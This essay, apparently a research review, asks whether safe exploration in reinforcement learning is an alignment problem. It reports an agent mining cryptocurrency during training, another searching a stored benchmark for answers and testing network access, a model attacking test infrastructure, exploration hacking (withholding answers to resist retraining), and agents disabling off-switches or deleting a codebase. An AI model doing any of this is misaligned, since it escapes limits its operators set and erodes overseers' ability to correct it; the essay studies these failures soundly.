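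It is harder to tell whether exploration or a disposition explains the behaviour. The irregular timing of the alerts fits exploration, but their number is a poor measure of how often the agent misbehaved, since a firewall detects only the kinds of activity it is configured to flag. The mining involved a purposeful series of steps, which might suggest a disposition to acquire resources. But a language model can also produce such a series without having that disposition, because similar ones appear in its training text.

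Wang and colleagues call the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which fits either explanation. Their account of the incident omits how many episodes were involved, how those episodes scored, how far training had progressed, and the agent's written reasoning. Without that information, the evidence doesn't establish whether ROME was seeking resources for its own ends or merely exploring.

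OpenAI's September incident looks more like reward hacking. The agent had to identify a person from a set of clues. According to Business Standard, the agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and searched a stored copy of the benchmark for the answer. It began testing its network access only after that search failed. However, OpenAI said the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour".

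That penalty is evidence against the simplest reward hacking explanation, in which the agent learned during this training run that going online earned reward. The agent could still have picked up the habit in earlier training. If it had never gone online before, the penalty may also have had no chance to deter it, just as a penalty for falling off a cliff can't prevent the first fall. OpenAI classifies attempts to get around restrictions as misalignment.

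OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the clearest sign of reinforcement. It reports that out-of-bounds behaviour became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July incident, and that training reinforced this behaviour. The rate would be expected to rise if the model were reward hacking, but not if it were only sampling such actions by chance. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's later conduct in evaluations.

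OpenAI later tested for this kind of conduct directly by giving models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and recording whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That rate is too high for a finished model to be acting by chance, so GPT-5.6 Sol had some learned tendency to behave this way. Astra's result suggests that developers can train a model not to do this, at least under those conditions. But every exercise gave the models a reason to cheat, so the test can't distinguish a habit of cheating from a broader disposition to seek access.

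### Logs and experiments that would decide

Developers already hold much of the information that would help settle the dispute. The most useful log would record every harmful action, the total number of attempts, and when in training each attempt took place. Researchers could then plot the rate of harmful actions over training instead of counting alerts. They could also compare rewards for attempts at the same task with and without the harmful action. A rising rate, together with higher rewards for attempts that include the action, would be strong evidence of reward hacking.

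*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which researchers logged how often the model cheated, how often its reasoning contained words related to hacking, and how far its outputs had moved from those of the original model. Written reasoning can reveal what an agent was trying to do, but the agent may leave out its real reasons. If training penalises an agent for writing about cheating, the agent may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

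Researchers could rerun the affected tasks in a properly isolated copy of the environment, using versions of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. If the earliest version misbehaves as often as the last, the tendency came from pretraining or from imitating examples. Researchers could also lower the sampling temperature to see whether the harmful action becomes rarer, much as Saunders and colleagues did with their Pong agent.

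Researchers could help distinguish reward hacking from a general disposition to acquire resources by changing what the agent gains from misbehaving. They could make each task easy enough that the agent can earn full reward honestly, or place it in unrelated tasks where the same action earns nothing. In both cases, an agent that misbehaves only to get reward should mostly stop, whereas one with the general disposition should continue.

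These experiments need many attempts when the harmful action is rare. If an agent does something once in 100,000 attempts, researchers need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and several times more to compare two versions of a model. They could reduce the number by starting each test just before the point where the agent misbehaved, but they would learn less about how often the agent reaches that point.

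### Safety training that survives later training

Ignorance of the rules probably does not account for what ROME did, since language models can usually explain why mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers is wrong. This prior knowledge gives them an advantage over a robot that falls off a cliff for the first time, but only if they act on it.

Many language-model agents act without first finding out what they need to know. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested models on 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without saying by how much. One model guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's record. All 19 *open-weight* models (models that anyone can download) in the tests scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding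 out more, even though the four that Plaut later trained had already received safety training from their developers.

Plaut trained those four models further with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of recorded attempts to make the better-rated one more likely. After training on safety ratings, the model that had guessed the dose asked the user for it instead. Plaut then trained the safer models on helpfulness ratings alone. They kept 84% of the safety gain on average, although Plaut had expected them to lose most of it.

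The percentage is measured relative to models trained only for helpfulness. For example, if models scored 2.5 out of 3 after safety training alone and 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, 84% persistence would mean a score of 2.34 after both. Gains in helpfulness persisted much less. When Plaut trained models for helpfulness first and then for safety, between 4% and 11% of those gains remained on average.

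This is encouraging for safe exploration because it suggests that an agent can start reinforcement learning with cautious habits and keep most of them while it learns to be useful. But Plaut's models learned from fixed recordings and never explored during training. An agent that tries its own actions may discover that careless ones earn more reward, and reinforcement could then gradually make it less cautious. Safer models were also consistently less helpful in Plaut's tests, so training for performance would tend to reduce caution.

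Plaut also acknowledges that the four models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), that the study used only one benchmark, and that the helpfulness training may have been too weak. Plaut cites a contrary result from Zhan and colleagues (2025), who found that training search agents to be helpful could make them less safe, even without malicious examples in the data. Their study concerned harmful requests, while Plaut's tasks were mostly legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. Plaut's tasks are closer to what happens when an agent explores, but one study of small models is not enough to show that the effects of safety training would persist through a large reinforcement learning run.

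### Learning hazards from one-bit warnings

Prior knowledge can also help an agent learn from very few accidents. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested this on five of the small grid environments that Leike and colleagues designed, including whisky and gold. The agent saw its reward but not a separate safety score. After each step, it received one bit indicating only whether the step had been dangerous. The descriptions it was given did not mention safety.

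The agent's weights stayed fixed. After every three episodes, the language model reviewed them, looked for patterns in the warnings, and rewrote its rules in plain English for the next round. In one environment, pushing a box straight down traps it permanently in a corner, and the safe detour reduces the visible reward by 2 points. The agent inferred that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and took the detour.

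Gallego reports that agents found safe behaviour within one or two rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five environments. Rainbow and A2C had more than 100 accidents in the island test. That was a different task, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a language model can learn far more from each warning. The language model's rules are also written down, where people can check them and further training can't erase them.

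The model generally needed the danger signal to learn to act safely. When Gallego withheld it and had the model reflect on reward alone, safety sometimes got worse. In a boat-racing environment, Claude normally went round the track in the right direction and scored 20 on the hidden measure. After reflecting only on reward, it scored a median of −10, and its actions in the final round triggered 45 warnings that it was not shown. Whisky and gold was an exception. The agent learned to avoid the whisky without warnings because drinking it also lowers the visible reward.

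Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average and by 59% in the worst environment. None of these tests included harmful actions that triggered no warning. Such missed dangers are likely to be a more serious problem in practice, because the agent gets no signal that it should write a rule against the action.

The signal was also unrealistically good because it came immediately, identified the exact step in the main tests, and was based on a safety score that the designers had already written. A single bit for the whole episode worked about as well, though sometimes a round later, which makes the method more practical. But the warning still comes after the dangerous step, so the agent needs an environment where it can survive a few mistakes. ROME's firewall provided a similar signal, but it arrived outside the training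 system, and the researchers had to match the alerts to episodes afterwards before the agent could learn from them.

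## Whether safe exploration is an alignment problem

Whether safe exploration is an alignment problem depends partly on what "alignment" means. If a language-model agent mines cryptocurrency because it happened to try an unlikely command, its developers need a safer way for it to explore. If it does so because it has learned to seek resources in every task, they need to change its goal, and many researchers would call only the second fix alignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition of alignment, the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intended. It adds that current research deals in practice only with behaviour, because scientists largely don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. Much of the field therefore uses a looser definition, getting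 AI to behave as intended.

A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to hover is an alignment failure under the looser definition, because nobody intended the crash. If alignment means having the right goal, the helicopter can be aligned and still crash because it hasn't yet learned how to hover. Agreeing on a definition would still leave two practical disagreements, about whether agents will learn to explore safely just by becoming more capable and whether their exploration will reveal that they have the wrong goal.

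### The right objective with too little knowledge

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what went wrong in the design. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, and scalable oversight concerns a right objective that is impractical to check often. They put safe exploration in a third group, where the objective is right but the agent knows too little. They described the task as keeping exploratory actions from doing harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring.

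Leike and colleagues divided safety problems into two classes, *specification* and *robustness*, and put safe exploration in the second. Each of their grid environments has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers want. The reward and the score differ in specification problems and match in robustness problems.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" argues that any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, since a more robust agent would collect more reward. A faulty reward is a specification problem, and the agent has no incentive to correct it. In the paper's boat race, an agent can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by completing laps, so it loses nothing by never racing. The paper therefore suggests that safety researchers should give specification problems higher priority.

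The argument works for mistakes that the agent survives. A robot that falls into the water misses the 50 points at the goal, so training makes falls rarer. But the agents on the island could learn from more than 100 falls only because each new episode started with a working robot. With only one robot, the first fall would end training before the lost points could change the agent's behaviour.

An agent can also respond to an incentive in advance if it can foresee the loss. A robot that knows it isn't waterproof can avoid the water on its first visit. But the robot's knowledge protects it, and a stronger incentive can't replace that knowledge.

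The incentive also covers only harm that reduces the agent's reward. If a drone injures a bystander and flies on, its reward may not change. By Leike and colleagues' test, this would be a specification problem, even if the drone had not learned that it could hurt anyone.

The same damage can therefore belong to either class, depending on whether the designers penalize it in the reward. In the grid environment with the box, trapping the box in a corner lowers the hidden score by 10 points. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem because the agent's reward leaves out that penalty. If the reward had included it, the same push would have been a robustness problem.

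Even the island test doesn't fit its class neatly. The final return doesn't count falls during training, so the researchers had to plot them separately.

### What counts as an accident

In 2020, Evan Hubinger questioned whether "avoiding accidental mistakes" was a clear description of the problem. What counts as an accident depends on the standard used. To an engineer, it is any unintended failure, which covers most of AI safety. Judged by the training objective, an accident is behaviour that scores badly, so every failure to cope with a new situation would count.

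Hubinger thought it made most sense to define accidents from the agent's own point of view, as failures the agent didn't intend or wouldn't endorse. This definition applies only to agents coherent enough to have intentions. For such an agent, avoiding accidents means being good at achieving its goals, which Hubinger considered a matter of capability and not really a safety problem. An agent with a harmful goal would meet this standard if it did the harm without making mistakes.

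Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied that the engineer's point of view makes sense for current systems. Someone training a self-driving car wants to finish training without any collisions, and can use their knowledge to guide it. One of Shah's examples was work by Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocked an agent's dangerous actions. But Shah agreed that this definition would not suit very powerful AI, because it judges mistakes from the position of an engineer outside the system.

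Shah's reply is convincing for current methods. Researchers can now define safe exploration without mentioning accidents or intentions. Wendl and colleagues, for example, require expected harm to stay below a fixed limit in every episode.

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. Hubinger regarded constraints as part of the objective, written in a slightly different form, so choosing them would belong mainly to *outer alignment*, the task of giving the training process an objective that matches what people want. That seems right for choosing constraints, but an agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do can still violate a perfectly chosen one. Hubinger accepted that constraints are also part of safe exploration when they restrict how an agent gathers experience.

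### Exploring within an episode and across episodes

Hubinger replaced the definition based on accidents with one based on Shah's distinction between two kinds of exploration. Suppose a robot helicopter carries a heavy load on half its flights and a light one on the others, and can't tell which it has. A short test climb lowers the score by 0.2 points, but knowing the weight adds 1 point over the rest of the flight. The climb therefore raises the average score by 0.8 points, and training on flight scores can teach the helicopter to make it.

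In *within-episode* exploration, an agent finds out what situation it is in and uses that information before the episode ends. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Its designers varied the conditions between games, and the program learned to check how much health a monster called Roshan had in each game.

*Across-episode* exploration collects experience that improves later episodes. For example, trying a new control setting may lower the score on one flight and improve scores only on later flights. Standard training rewards the agent for its score within each episode, so it doesn't reward the agent for accepting a lower score now to do better later. Designers have to encourage this exploration separately, with random moves, an entropy bonus or a curiosity bonus, and any of these can make the agent do worse in the current episode.

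Hubinger concluded that safe exploration research is about making across-episode exploration less damaging to the reward the agent earns. This matters most when a system learns while operating in the real world, where it might crash a car to get more data about crashes.

Shah asked for an example of better across-episode exploration that would not also count as preventing an accidental mistake. Hubinger did not give one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful idea. The new definition helps explain why training leads to dangerous trials, but without such an example, it's hard to see what researchers should do differently.

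Ray, who had worked on the Safety Gym test environments, expected the boundaries between episodes to become obsolete. People learn without episodes, and if agents did the same, the two kinds of exploration would merge. Hubinger agreed that the distinction blurs when a system keeps learning during use. Shah thought it would still matter whether training itself encourages a particular kind of exploration or designers have to add it. Episodes were still in use in 2026, when Wendl and colleagues' race car relied on resets.

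Ray also doubted that there would be a sharp line between accidents and other undesirable behaviour. The owner of a robot arm wants it to avoid hitting a table, but also to avoid moving in a way that slowly wears out its joints, even though that wear is not an accident. Ray thought an important aim was for agents to learn this from as little experience as possible, whereas with current methods an agent can hit a wall many times before it learns to avoid it.

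Ray expected that, for the moment, faster learning would probably also make exploration safer. Later, designers might have to accept slower learning of other skills so that the agent learns about safety sooner. This view treats safe exploration as largely a capability problem. It suits harms that are tolerable a few times, such as hitting a wall, but reducing collisions with pedestrians from a million to one would still not be good enough.

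Another participant suggested treating the whole series of episodes as a single problem of keeping regret low. If a catastrophe were worse than all other losses combined, an algorithm with low regret would have to avoid it while still gathering useful information. Safe exploration would then have the same aim as learning in general.

The proposal is simple, but it lets good episodes make up for a disastrous one. Suppose designers set the penalty for a serious injury at 1,000 points. An agent that causes one injury, but otherwise earns 2 points more per episode than a careful agent, will be 1,000 points ahead after 1,000 episodes. Low regret may also be impossible to guarantee, as when an agent must choose without help between two paths, one of which is fatal.

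### Exploration that leaves a wrong goal in place

Hubinger had raised a different worry in 2019, about exploration by an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Designers might train an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and then put it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, reach the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow because it had learned to look for the arrow. Hubinger found the last outcome especially worrying, since the agent would be using its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

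An agent looking for the arrow has a reason to explore the larger maze, which makes it better at finding arrows. But it has no reason to visit both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which one its designers care about, because the answer wouldn't help it reach the arrow. Exploration can therefore make the agent more capable without correcting its goal. Hubinger used the term *objective exploration* for exploring to learn which goal is intended, and wanted agents to actively look for information that helps people correct the agents' goals.

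Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore it. Suppose the agent thinks the arrow and the end of the maze are equally likely to be the real goal, and someone scores the result. Visiting both takes extra steps in one maze, but the agent learns where to go in all the others, so the detour is worthwhile. Hubinger answered that giving an agent the right uncertainty could be quite difficult. Training in the small mazes wouldn't produce it, because an agent certain that the arrow is the goal scores just as well there as one that has doubts.

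Shah also objected to using one name for two problems. An agent may do damage because it doesn't know better, or it may explore in a way intended to deceive or hurt people. Shah considered these almost unrelated and thought that only the first should be called safe exploration, which is how machine learning researchers already used the term.

Keeping the two problems separate is useful because a remedy for one can make the other worse. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a more deliberate version of the problem that worried Hubinger. In *exploration hacking*, an agent withholds its best answers during training so that further training won't change its behaviour. This could work because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent tries.

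The agenda leaves open whether exploration hacking happens in practice. One possible remedy it lists is an entropy bonus, which would also slightly favour an agent that sometimes steps off a cliff. This conflict hardly matters when a model only writes answers to exam questions, but it would matter for an agent that acts on real systems.

### Accepting correction after the damage

An agent is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist being shut down or having its goal changed. A 2015 list of five requirements for corrigibility includes not creating new agents that resist shutdown. A later essay, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, treats this requirement as a special case of safe exploration. It compares creating such an agent to starting a nuclear war or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, because each could kill everyone or do irreversible damage even if the AI responsible would accept being shut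 down.

In the discussion that followed, the essay's author put manipulating the programmers in the same category because its effects would be drastic and permanent. But the essay treats the central requirement, that an agent not resist shutdown, as separate from safe exploration. It argues that designers can make an agent avoid irreversible damage by having it prefer outcomes that are close to the starting state and easy to reverse, but that they can't easily express a willingness to be shut down as a preference between outcomes.

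The essay stretches the meaning of exploration. An agent may know exactly what will happen when it builds a dangerous successor, so learning more wouldn't stop it. By the test Amodei and colleagues use, the objective is at fault. If safe exploration includes such cases, it clearly belongs to alignment, but that doesn't settle whether alignment also covers a helicopter controller that has the right goal and hasn't yet learned to fly.

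One reader also asked how an agent could tell from the state of the world in 100 years whether someone had been manipulated in 2032. The author acknowledged that the tools for making an AI choose low-impact, reversible actions don't exist yet.

Corrigibility doesn't remove the need for safe exploration, as a more recent method illustrates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and can give up 1 point to disable its off-switch. Hudson first lets the agent refuse corrections without losing points, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch.

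The agent then receives the score it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It gets 10 points plus the bonus if it leaves the switch alone and accepts correction, but at most 9 points plus the bonus if it disables the switch. In a small grid experiment, agents trained this way mostly disabled an improper shutdown signal and accepted a proper one, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did.

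Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and suggests further research on incentives for cautious behaviour. Willingness to accept correction is useful after a recoverable mistake, but it doesn't help an agent recognise an irreversible mistake before making it.

### Where current research agendas place the problem

Some recent surveys still include safe exploration, usually near robustness. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists it as an example topic under "Safe reinforcement learning & control", next to distributional shift and measuring uncertainty. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists it as one of four kinds of accident in the "classical AI safety framing". That survey groups safety with robustness because the two share defences, such as enforcing constraints.

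Other documents treat safe exploration as part of the field's history or leave it out of their headings. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists it among the five problems that defined the technical agenda in 2016, then names alignment, control and interpretability as the key approaches that emerged from that agenda.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which succeeds the 2025 Singapore document and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, does not list safe exploration in its table of contents. It discusses irreversible actions under the topic of limits on an agent's autonomy, with sandboxing as the remedy. Its example is an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. That agent was already in use, whereas safe exploration concerns harm during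 learning.

Despite the missing heading, steering committee member Stuart Russell had worked on the problem, co-writing the 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor for help.

Some agendas cover reinforcement learning but focus on failures other than unsafe exploration. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a 2025 review of the field, has an entry for "RL safety" with 11 papers. The entry describes the main problems as learning the right reward, goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and agents that exploit the wording of a specification. UK AISI's RL agenda deals mainly with agents that manipulate their training or oversight.

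The main text of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists safety teams at Google DeepMind for subjects such as interpretability, amplified oversight and loss of control. None is named after safe exploration, although DeepMind researchers built the island test in 2017. A team's name doesn't show everything it works on, but these agendas give more prominence to agents with bad goals than to agents that don't know what is dangerous.

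### What turns on the classification

*Simplifying Corrigibility* says its author knew of no AI safety researchers working on safe exploration, though a later edit mentions one talk. That count is far too low if the term includes learning without dangerous trials. Researchers published many methods for this in 2025 and 2026, mostly for robots and control systems.

Safe exploration methods in robotics rely on engineers being able to measure hazards, such as a steep slope or a collision. Agents that operate computers can cause harm that is harder to measure, and their developers rely heavily on sandboxes. If AI companies regard safe exploration as a robotics problem, they may not invest in adapting other methods, such as starting from a safe policy or asking a mentor, to these agents.

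The classification also affects what counts as success. Someone who sees safe exploration as a capability problem may judge the finished agent, while an engineer worried about damage will count the harm done throughout training. Someone worried about alignment will also want to know whether training exposed any wrong goals. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. The maze agent might reach the green arrow without hitting a wall, which would give it a perfect accident record despite its wrong goal. An agent that deliberately avoided informative trials could have an equally good record.

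More capable agents will probably avoid many accidents, but they still need to recognise when they know too little and stop in time. In tests by Liu and colleagues, that skill was only weakly related to how well models performed tasks.

Research on overseeing advanced AI may not fill this gap. UK AISI notes that this research typically aims for guarantees in settings where no single failure is catastrophic. An agent that could cause a catastrophe on its first attempt falls outside those settings, even if its goal is the one its designers intended.
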